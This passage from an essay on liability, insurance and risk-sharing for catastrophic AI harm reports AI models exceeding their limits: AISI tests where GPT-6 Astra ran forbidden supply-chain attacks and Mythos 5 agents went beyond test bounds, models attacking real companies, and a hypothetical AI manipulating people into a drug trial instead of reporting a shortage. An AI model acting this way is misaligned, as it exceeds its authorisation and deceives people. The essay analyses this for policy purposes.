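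If a disaster happens first, Weinstein's reasoning would help the victims only in limited circumstances. The number of leading developers is close to his figure of five or ten, and it would be fairly easy to prove that they were jointly aware of the danger. As long as no body can set rules for them all, it would be harder to prove that they could jointly reduce it. And if computer records showed which model did the damage, the other developers could cite his treatment of the three families, whom he allowed to sue only the company that had made the cap.

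## How much of the total risk does one AI developer add?

If rival AI developers act separately, one would like to know how much of the danger comes from each. Take three developers, also called A, B and C, whose chances of causing a catastrophe over the next decade are 2%, 1% and 1%. These figures are invented, like all the others in this example. If the three chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

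1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99) = 3.95%

One could find B's share by removing B and recalculating the total, as climate scientists do with one oil company's emissions. The total falls by 0.97 points, to 2.98%. The drop is slightly less than B's own 1% because A or C might have caused a catastrophe anyway. This overlap grows as the developers' individual chances rise. If the chances were 40%, 20% and 20%, the total would be 61.6%, and removing B would lower it by only 9.6 points, compared with B's own 20%.

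The assumption that A and C would carry on as before is a much bigger problem than the overlap. If B closed, A and C might feel less pressure to hurry and might spend longer on testing. Or A might take over B's customers, so that more people relied on A's models for more things.

| What happens when B leaves | A's chance | C's chance | New total | Drop in points | Drop as a share of 3.95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
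| Nothing else changes | 2% | 1% | 2.98% | 0.97 | 25% |
| The race eases | 1.5% | 0.75% | 2.24% | 1.71 | 43% |
| A takes B's customers | 2.8% | 1% | 3.77% | 0.18 | 5% |
| Both | 2.3% | 0.75% | 3.03% | 0.92 | 23% |

If A's chance rose above 2.98% while C's stayed at 1%, B's departure would increase the total risk. B's share could therefore be negative or more than two-fifths of the total, even though B's own chance of causing a catastrophe is 1% in both cases. Calculating the share requires a model of how B's rivals would respond. The share may also depend on how long after B's departure it is measured, since customers can switch within weeks but a race might take years to slow down.

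*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens given that it hasn't already. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The hazards of independent developers also add up, so their shares always sum to the whole, and B's share would be about a quarter. Adding hazards accounts for the overlap but not for how the rivals would respond. The paper also assumes that safety research done now protects later models. If A and C use B's research, B's departure could make their models more dangerous.

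### Has anyone estimated a share?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have estimated one named developer's share of the total risk, and the total itself is disputed. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 AI models, which averaged 10.2%. The middle 90% of those estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human experts' estimates did not converge. The models' agreement is weak evidence because they were trained on much of the same text. The paper's figure also isn't divided among developers.

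Saeri and colleagues asked experts about kinds of actor, not individual companies. The experts thought that cost-effective precautions by companies and governments would make all 24 risks less severe. Even so, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five of them.

Public debate about Anthropic mostly concerns whether its presence makes the world safer at all. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through a critic's complaints about the company, including its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The comment makes sense if a less careful developer would take Anthropic's place (the table's third row), while the complaints about spending make sense if Anthropic is driving the race (the second row).

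In November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement about the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center's newsletter, reports more than 1,000 signatories. The signatures show that many people are concerned, but they don't provide an estimate of what A and C would do.

### What Anthropic means by "marginal risk"

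Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

An earlier version of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world might become less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen.

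The policy puts some conditions on using this argument. If Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish more of its reasoning. It must:

- compare its models and precautions with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- set out any benefits of continuing;
- report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

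If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, interprets this promise as a way for the company to signal concern about the whole industry.

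The argument's weak point is the word "unavoidably". Suppose that whenever one of the three developers left, a rival took its customers and that rival's chance rose to 2.8%. If A left, B would be at 2.8% and C at 1%. If C left, A would be at 2.8% and B at 1%. The total would fall by 0.18 points whichever developer left, so each could truthfully say that it added less than 0.2 points, even though together they add 3.95. As in the reservoir variant, each firm takes the other two firms' behaviour as given. The argument may still be a good reason for B not to stop alone, but it is a poor reason not to offer to stop if the others will.

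The policy covers a few of these cases. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it promises to match or exceed their overall precautions, and to delay until it can. These promises make Anthropic's behaviour depend on its rivals', which is another reason its share of the risk can't be a fixed number.

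Marginal risk is also different from "uplift", which Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) defines as how much more harm someone caused with AI than without it. Suppose a criminal has a 10% chance of success without AI, 29% with developer A's model and 30% with developer B's. B's uplift is 20 percentage points, but its marginal risk is 1 percentage point if the criminal would otherwise have used A's model. Both numbers are correct, and a developer that wants to look safe will prefer to report its marginal risk.

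### Ratings in words

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that a model deliberately undermines the people using it. The report breaks the risk into several types. For each type, it multiplies the probability that the problem exists, the harm expected if it does, and the fraction of that harm that precautions would fail to stop. It rates most of these terms in words ("low", "somewhat low" or "very low") rather than numbers, although the version history of Anthropic's policy says that its risk reports "quantify risk" (Anthropic, 2026).

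Ratings such as "low" and "somewhat low" aren't numbers, so nobody can multiply them and compare the result with another company's. The report's eight pathways to disaster also include one in which Anthropic's model undermines research at a rival developer. If that happened, removing either company might prevent the disaster, so the same risk would count toward both companies' shares.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the model and its safety tests, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded a verdict from its February report.

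Outside reviewers have agreed with only some of the ratings. After reviewing the February report, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

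METR saw a private version of the August report and other confidential data, which most outsiders can't see. The American congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic was withholding the logs, so nobody outside the company could check its assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented three of the incidents. Admitting mistakes is to a company's credit, but it complicates comparisons between developers, because one that looks for fewer failures will have fewer to report.

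### Seven things one could measure

A regulator or insurer might give up on shares of total risk and compare developers by something easier to observe.

| Measure | What it captures | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (the amount of calculation used to build a model) | Roughly how powerful the model may be | Use more efficient methods, or do more of the calculation after training |
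| Revenue | How much the developer sells, and what it could afford to pay | Give models away or book sales through another company |
| Usage | How many chances a model has to do harm | Count requests differently or leave out internal use |
| Capability thresholds | Whether a model could help with the worst harms | Choose weak tests or rewrite the threshold |
| Tendency to exceed instructions | How often a model does what nobody authorised | Train it on the test, or let it learn to recognise tests |
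| Security | How easily someone could steal the model | Meet the written standard while leaving other routes open |
| Release of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Whether others can run and alter the model beyond the developer's control | Release through an affiliate, or release a version just below a limit |

Compute, revenue and usage measure the size of a business better than its danger. Compute is also hard for outsiders to check, and Anthropic lists a model's size and cost among the details that its external reviewers may have to keep secret. Financial data have improved because Anthropic has filed the documents for its share sale with the American financial regulator. But revenue would not reflect the company's most capable model in July 2026, which was for internal use only. Public usage figures would leave out both that model and the contractors' 133 million exchanges.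 As with market share in the DES cases, none of the three measures reduces a company's share of responsibility if it is careful.

Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but developers usually write their own. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. The company revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and says it has been difficult to put into practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects any leading developer whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. A threshold is also a crude measure of a developer's share of the risk, because a model just below it counts the same as a harmless one.

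Security matters because a thief might run a model without its safeguards. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mention a level of protection defined by the research organisation RAND, but a company can't publish every detail of its defences without helping attackers. Whether a company has released a model's weights is much easier to observe, since other people can download them. Release doesn't measure how dangerous the model is, so it is most useful as a multiplier for a measure of capability.

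That leaves a model's tendency to exceed instructions, which is perhaps the most interesting of the seven and the hardest to measure.

### The UK institute's comparisons

The best outside evidence on capability and behaviour comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models from several developers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes its set of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks. On the expert-level tasks, the average pass rates were:

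| Model | Developer | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

The two companies' best models differ by less than 3 points, while each company's two models differ by about 20. A share based on these scores would change with almost every release.

In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and a setup error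 gave the models more access than AISI intended. All three are OpenAI models, so the results show how fast one developer's models improved but not how its rivals' models would perform.

Another AISI test measured whether models would attack software outside the scope of a simulated exercise. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block attacks. It said the test's main limitation was that models may behave differently if they notice they are in a simulation. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so some of the difference between models may come from weaker ones trying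 and failing.

By contrast, OpenAI's system card for Astra describes it as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This result and the one from the hacking exercise could both be right, because ordinary coding offers few of the temptations of a hacking exercise. Giving Astra a single score would require deciding how much each kind of task should count.

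Only one of AISI's published results on unauthorised behaviour covers two developers, and it came from an accident. AISI reviewed 122 runs of a test in which the models had live internet access and found 19 cases of an agent going beyond the limits of the test, all within 10 runs. Of these cases, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and 2 came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35.

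These figures don't establish that Mythos 5 is several times as dangerous. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI didn't offer them as a comparison or show that the conditions matched, and that one Mythos 5 agent accounted for most of the cases. The filters were off here too. OpenAI adds that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which AISI thinks may have contributed.

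Even a fair comparison of models with their safeguards off would measure only part of the risk a developer adds. Suppose one developer's model attempts a forbidden attack in 29.2% of cases and its safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, while another developer's model attempts an attack in only 6.3% of cases but its safeguards stop 90%. Attacks get through in about 0.3% of cases for the first developer and 0.6% for the second, so the first developer is safer even though its model behaved much worse in the test.

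## Can parties be made to pay before the disaster?

Even if a regulator could measure each developer's risk exactly, the developers might not have the money to pay for a disaster. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion plans a release that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. It can lose at most $50 billion, or 5% of the damage. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $5 billion but save the developer only $250 million on average, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy it.

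The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) that parties who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover damages they could never have paid themselves. Some disasters would also leave no working court, so even the richest developer would pay nothing.

An ex ante charge avoids both problems by making parties pay for the risk they create, before any harm occurs. If the developer had to pay the expected damage in advance, it would owe $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it, so it would choose to spend $1 billion on the safeguard. Setting the charge is hard because someone must first find out that the risk is 1%. American law already requires nuclear plants and banks to pay towards disasters in advance, or commit in advance to paying, even though regulators don't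 know the risk so precisely. Until the end of 2025, the United States also taxed oil companies to pay for future spills.

### A bill for every reactor

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the several industries it compares, though it accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. In the 1950s, American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident might cost more than they owned. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what reactor owners owe and guarantees victims a source of money. After a severe release of radiation, the owners also give up most of their legal defences.

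According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, every nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance, for which a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025. If damage from an accident exceeds that amount, the owners of 95 reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that a possible 5% surcharge would bring total coverage to about $16.3 billion.

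Reactor owners pay the insurance premium before any accident, but they pay nothing towards the second layer of coverage until one happens. They then pay at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount.

Suppose a reactor accident does $10 billion of damage. The plant's insurer pays $500 million, and owners owe $100 million for each reactor they have, including the one that failed. A careful owner therefore pays as much per reactor as the careless one. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear the cost. The careless owner also loses its reactor, but what it pays for harm to the public hardly depends on how careful it was.

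Equal shares do give each owner a reason to watch the others. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, says the owners' mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on good practice. In one case a company ignored warnings, so the Institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. This is encouraging evidence that competitors can supervise one another. But Trout also credits the fear of losing public trust and the constant threat of regulation, so equal shares may explain only part of this supervision.

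Because the Act charges by the reactor, the amount owed also depends on what counts as one reactor. The Act treats a plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each as a single reactor, so its owner would owe up to $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Owners pay nothing into the second layer for reactors below 100 megawatts. A charge on each AI model or each developer would be open to similar disputes over what counts as one.

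No accident has used the second layer. The largest set of claims came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The system worked well for this moderate accident, but that is little evidence of how it would handle a large one. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. A similar accident in the United States would reach the owners' limit at $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay any more.

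Critics of the Act therefore call the limit a subsidy. Trout, who wants a similar limit for AI developers, replies that bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. If the law capped liability at $200 billion and required a developer worth $50 billion to insure up to the cap, victims could recover four times as much as before. This is a good answer to critics who compare the cap with present law, but the developer would still escape four-fifths of a $1 trillion loss. Trout thinks a much higher cap would lead developers to do less rather than take more care, but if a model is dangerous enough, the public may need them to do less.

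Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks capping liability makes sense only if the purpose of liability is compensation. Regulators also know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would make the most advanced AI safe, so he wants to rely more on liability to prevent harm.

### Nine cents a barrel

American oil companies have paid for spills in advance through a tax that goes into a federal fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) traces the tax to 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The most recent rate was 9 cents per barrel of domestic crude oil or imported petroleum. The fund pays for the government's immediate response to a spill and for claims from people it harms, and the government then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.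 A responsible party whose costs exceed its legal liability limit can claim the difference from the fund.

A tax on barrels is easy to calculate but ignores how carefully a company handles them. A firm that moves 100 million barrels without a spill owes $9 million, the same as a firm that moves the same amount through leaking pipes. The tax also doesn't apply to crude oil from oil sands, although the fund can pay to clean that oil up.

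The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 financial year, up from $485 million in 2006. That is enough for ordinary spills but not for the worst ones. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP and other companies paid about $67 billion themselves, seven times the fund's 2024 balance. If a smaller company that couldn't afford this caused a similar spill today, the fund could contribute at most $1.5 billion, because Congress limits spending on any one incident to keep the fund from running out of money.

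Congress has also let the tax expire three times, most recently on 31 December 2025, according to the US Internal Revenue Service. By 2024 the fund's interest alone exceeded its recent spending, so some people saw no need for further payments. That reasoning makes sense for a fund that covers routine spills, but long quiet periods are normal for a fund meant to cover one rare catastrophe, and they are no reason to stop saving.

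### Charging risky banks more

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays customers' insured deposits when an American bank fails. Banks fund it through regular premiums that depend partly on how risky each bank is. If, for illustration, the annual rate were 0.05% for a safe bank and 0.2% for a risky one, two banks that each paid premiums on $100 billion would owe $50 million and $200 million a year. The risky bank could save $150 million a year by becoming as safe as the other, even if no bank ever failed.

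The FDIC's insurance fund held $161.1 billion, or 1.48% of insured deposits, in the second quarter of 2026, according to FDIC figures reported by the ABA Banking Journal. RegReport's *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund* (2025) gives the legal minimum as 1.35% and the 2026 target as 2%. The fund stood at only 1.21% in June 2024, and the FDIC operated under a restoration plan until the second quarter of 2025. Premiums helped the fund recover, and they brought in $3.0 billion in the last three months of 2025, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*.

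A fund of 1.48% can protect depositors only because few banks fail at the same time. Its premiums can also be based on the records of thousands of banks, including many that failed. AI has only a few leading developers and no catastrophes to learn from, so a risk-based charge would rest on much weaker evidence, and the losses from a single failure might far exceed the fund.

### Damages for a near miss

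In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes. Weil objects that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has compensated for the deaths. He would therefore make companies pay before such a disaster. When an AI system does modest harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger, courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation.

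He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't find enough volunteers. It manipulates people into taking part instead of reporting the shortage, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and the punitive damages would reflect the chance that a system willing to deceive and coerce people could have done something catastrophic.

The size of the award depends on how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe. Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, awarding $10 billion for each near miss would make developers pay for the whole risk on average. If there are only 10, each award would have to be $1 trillion, and developers would again be judgment-proof. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that governments might then need to approve models before release, as they do medicines.

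His own argument suggests that the ratio may be worst for the most dangerous systems. A system that understood its situation might behave well until it could do serious damage, leaving no near misses for a court to punish. The proposal works much better for a clumsy system whose faults keep showing.

The breaches that Anthropic and other developers disclosed in July 2026 might qualify, since their models attacked real companies during security tests. A court would have to estimate how likely such behaviour was to lead to something far worse, then divide the award between a large developer and Irregular, the startup that supplied the test environments, which might be unable to pay its share. Weil also concedes that some contributions are too indirect for any lawsuit. If one company's published research leads its rivals to rush out a careless product, the victims can't realistically sue the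 company that published the research.

### Insurance without past losses

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends mandatory insurance for certain uses of AI, along with strict liability for some of the harm AI causes. Trout's version covers any event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, up to the cap, even if it was not at fault.

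Compulsory insurance corrects for developers' optimism about risk as well as their inability to pay for a disaster. Suppose three developers could release the same kind of model, and they estimate its chance of causing a disaster at 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The developer with the 0.5% estimate is the most likely to release it, so the market leader may be the company that most underestimates the danger. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. An insurer that based its premium on a 1% risk would make the most optimistic developer pay for that risk before any disaster, whatever its managers believed.

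Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so Trout expects them to do as nuclear insurers do and model the steps that could lead to an accident, as well as send engineers to inspect the plant. An insurer might estimate, for example, that thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing a model and a 5% chance of then using it in a major attack, which would cost $100 billion. The expected loss would be $100 million a year, and better security that halved the chance of theft would also halve the expected loss.

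The method is only as reliable as those guesses. If the true chance of misuse is 50% instead of 5%, the premium is a tenth of what it should be, and no run of small claims will reveal the mistake in time. The risk is harder to estimate than that of a nuclear accident, where engineers at least know how a reactor melts down. An insurer's estimate would still be useful because someone with money at stake would have to explain it, but it would deserve less confidence than the price of car insurance.

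A cap on the policy also means that the premium won't reflect damage above the cap. Suppose one release has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of damage and another has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. With a $200 billion limit, the insurer expects to pay $2 billion on either, so it has no reason to charge more for the second. The premium therefore gives developers a reason to make disasters less likely, but no reason to limit damage beyond $200 billion. No private insurer would charge for the risk of extinction either, since it would never have to pay.

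Insurers also need losses that don't all happen at once. Weil and colleagues warn that many businesses may build their products on the same few models. If an insurer's 1,000 customers all depend on one model, its risk may be spread much less than if they used different models. Trout expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they do for nuclear reactors. He thinks a single pool would also pay for safety research and press for stricter rules, because no competitor could benefit from those efforts without contributing. Such a pool could also use its monopoly to overcharge, so he suggests regulating its premiums or encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer.

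*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that major insurers are piloting policies for financial losses from chatbots that give false information, and that insurers at Lloyd's of London have begun to offer AI cover. Such losses are measurable and have identifiable victims. The policies are evidence that ordinary AI errors are insurable, but hardly any evidence that catastrophes are. In the United States, all property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, which does victims little harm because the Price-Anderson scheme covers them. If insurers excluded AI catastrophes in the same way, victims would have no such scheme.

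Making only the developer liable would spare victims a long argument about who in the supply chain was at fault. Germany and Austria contested a similar rule when governments drafted the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty on nuclear accidents, because it let careless suppliers escape liability. Tran expects the same dispute over AI and doubts that anyone could choose the right company to hold liable in such a fragmented industry. The choice is easier if the rule covers only frontier developers, which are few and relatively rich. The objection about careless suppliers remains, but it concerns blame and deterrence more than compensation.

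### Rivals who pay for each other

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the others should cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. He would estimate riskiness from figures such as computing power, number of parameters and AI revenue, none of which measures danger very well.

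Take the three developers whose chances of causing a catastrophe were 2%, 1% and 1%. Suppose A can pay $100 billion, B $100 billion and C $60 billion. If A causes the catastrophe, B and C owe equal parts of whatever A can't pay. The results, in billions of dollars, are:

| Damage | A pays | B pays | C pays | Victims lose | Victims would lose if only A were liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
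| 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 740 | 900 |

For a $1 trillion disaster, B's chance of ruin over the decade rises from 1% to almost 4%, because a disaster caused by A or C could now ruin it too. Persuading A to halve its risk would help B about as much as eliminating B's own risk. Friedman hopes this would lead developers to inspect one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

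Moral hazard seems a danger, since A knows that its rivals will pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is that A must first pay everything it can, so it loses the same $100 billion as it would without the scheme and has no new reason to be careless. But he worries that bankrupting A could interrupt important safety work or transfer its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. He considers alternatives, including making the others pay sooner and treating their money as a loan that A must repay. If the others started paying after A's first $50 billion and A never repaid them, A would have only half as much to lose, so the default should be that A pays everything it can first.

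Cooperation between rivals could also hide an agreement to raise prices or to set safety standards that newcomers can't afford. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under competition law, but would write an exemption into the statute to remove doubt. A narrow exemption for inspections and safety research seems reasonable if a regulator can see what the companies agree to.

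A less obvious kind of collusion could occur after the disaster. B and C would owe nothing unless a court held A liable, so they would have a strong reason to help A win or to keep quiet about what their inspections had found. Friedman recognises that his scheme depends on courts finding developers liable. Requiring inspectors to send their reports to the regulator as they write them would reduce the risk of such collusion.

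The scheme is weakest when one disaster bankrupts every payer. A catastrophe that turned the public against AI could destroy most of B's value within days, so B might be unable to pay $100 billion when victims needed it. Money that developers had already paid into a fund would be safer, as long as the fund didn't invest it in AI companies. But if they paid in a total of $10 billion a year, the fund would take twenty years to reach $200 billion, ignoring interest.

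Governments could guarantee the difference. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance provides at least €700 million for a nuclear accident, the country concerned at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more. Tran notes that cautious countries have asked why they should pay for other countries' mismanagement, and that public money would leave AI companies with the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. The case for public backing is stronger where a government helped develop the system or uses it. A government could also charge developers an annual fee for the guarantee, which would be another ex ante charge. But it would have no more data on past losses than a private insurer has when setting the price.

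## Which rules fit which kinds of AI disaster?

If nobody has paid in advance, the victims of an AI disaster have to rely on liability afterwards. How much that helps them depends on how the disaster happened. Suppose AI cuts the power to a whole region for several days. Three hundred people die, and the damage comes to $20 billion. There are five versions of this blackout:

- **One developer:** an agent built on A's model shuts down the grid.
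- **Shared model:** A trained the original model, and B trained it further before it shut down the grid.
- **Untraceable model:** attackers ran a model on their own computers, and nobody can tell whether it was A's, B's or C's.
- **Interacting agents:** agents built on A's, B's and C's models reacted to one another and together overloaded the grid.
- **Nobody left to pay:** the blackout was part of a much larger collapse that no court, developer or insurer survived.

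| Case | NESS test | Joint and several liability | Market share | Shapley value | Incentive for developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | Needs a record of what the model did, which usually exists | Matters only if other businesses are liable too | Charges rivals that did no harm | Gives A the whole loss if A is the only party | Good, up to what A can pay |
| Shared model | Needs tests of each version, possible if the developers kept them | Needs a list of who worked on the model | Doesn't measure who added the dangerous ability | Needs the same tests and an agreed comparison | Good for developers the law covers |
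| Untraceable model | Needs the model's identity, which nobody knows | Needs every possible developer in court | Needs figures for use and danger, which are roughly obtainable | Needs the model's identity | Rewards hard-to-trace releases, unless developers pay by share of risk |
| Interacting agents | Needs records from every agent and a way to rerun them | Needs proof that each agent was a cause | Ignores how the agents affected one another | Needs many reruns | Fair, but no developer controls the others' agents |
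| Nobody left to pay | May have an answer that nobody can use | Has nobody to collect from | Has nobody to collect from | Has no bill to divide | Almost none |

### A model bill and a European directive

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a bill for American states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The Act would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover only companies that have used more than a set amount of computing power in one training run (provisionally 10²⁶ operations) and control a model capable of such harm.

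The bill would make all frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes whoever trained the original model, substantially improved it or released its weights. The bill would exempt businesses that merely use a model, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users, though they would remain liable under other laws. It has no force unless a state passes it.

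The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which is already law, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable without proof of fault. Businesses liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. The directive applies to products that reach the EU market, or enter commercial use there, after 8 December 2026.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, for death, injury, lost private data and damage to property that they don't use solely for work. The families of the 300 dead could therefore claim, but the power company couldn't for its ruined equipment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand would owe compensation for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

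Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in November, but Reed Smith gives the date and number of Lithuania's act, so the count of three is probably right. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

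Britain may also begin to treat software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this in October. The Commission expects to issue its final report in late 2027.

### One developer's model

If the agent ran on A's servers, A's records should show what the agent did. The grid would have stayed up without the model's commands, so A is a cause under both the but-for test and the NESS test. Under the Shapley value, A owes the whole $20 billion if it is the only party. If the power company carelessly gave the agent control of the grid, and the blackout would not have happened otherwise, A and the power company each owe half.

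Under the ARCH Act, A owes the victims full compensation and can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. The European directive is more lenient, because a manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a great deal for AI, since developers often can't predict what a new model will do. Member states may remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

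American courts have so far dealt with much smaller harms. Ramakrishnan describes an early ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product. But American product liability applies only to products that a company has sold or distributed, so it wouldn't cover a blackout caused by a model that A used only internally, or by one that thieves had stolen. Negligence could cover both cases, and the ARCH Act would.

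In negligence cases, courts sometimes make it easier to prove that A's carelessness led to the blackout. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

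### A model built by more than one developer

Under joint and several liability, the victims of a shared model need only show that developers A and B are both liable, not what each contributed. A and B have to work out their shares afterwards.

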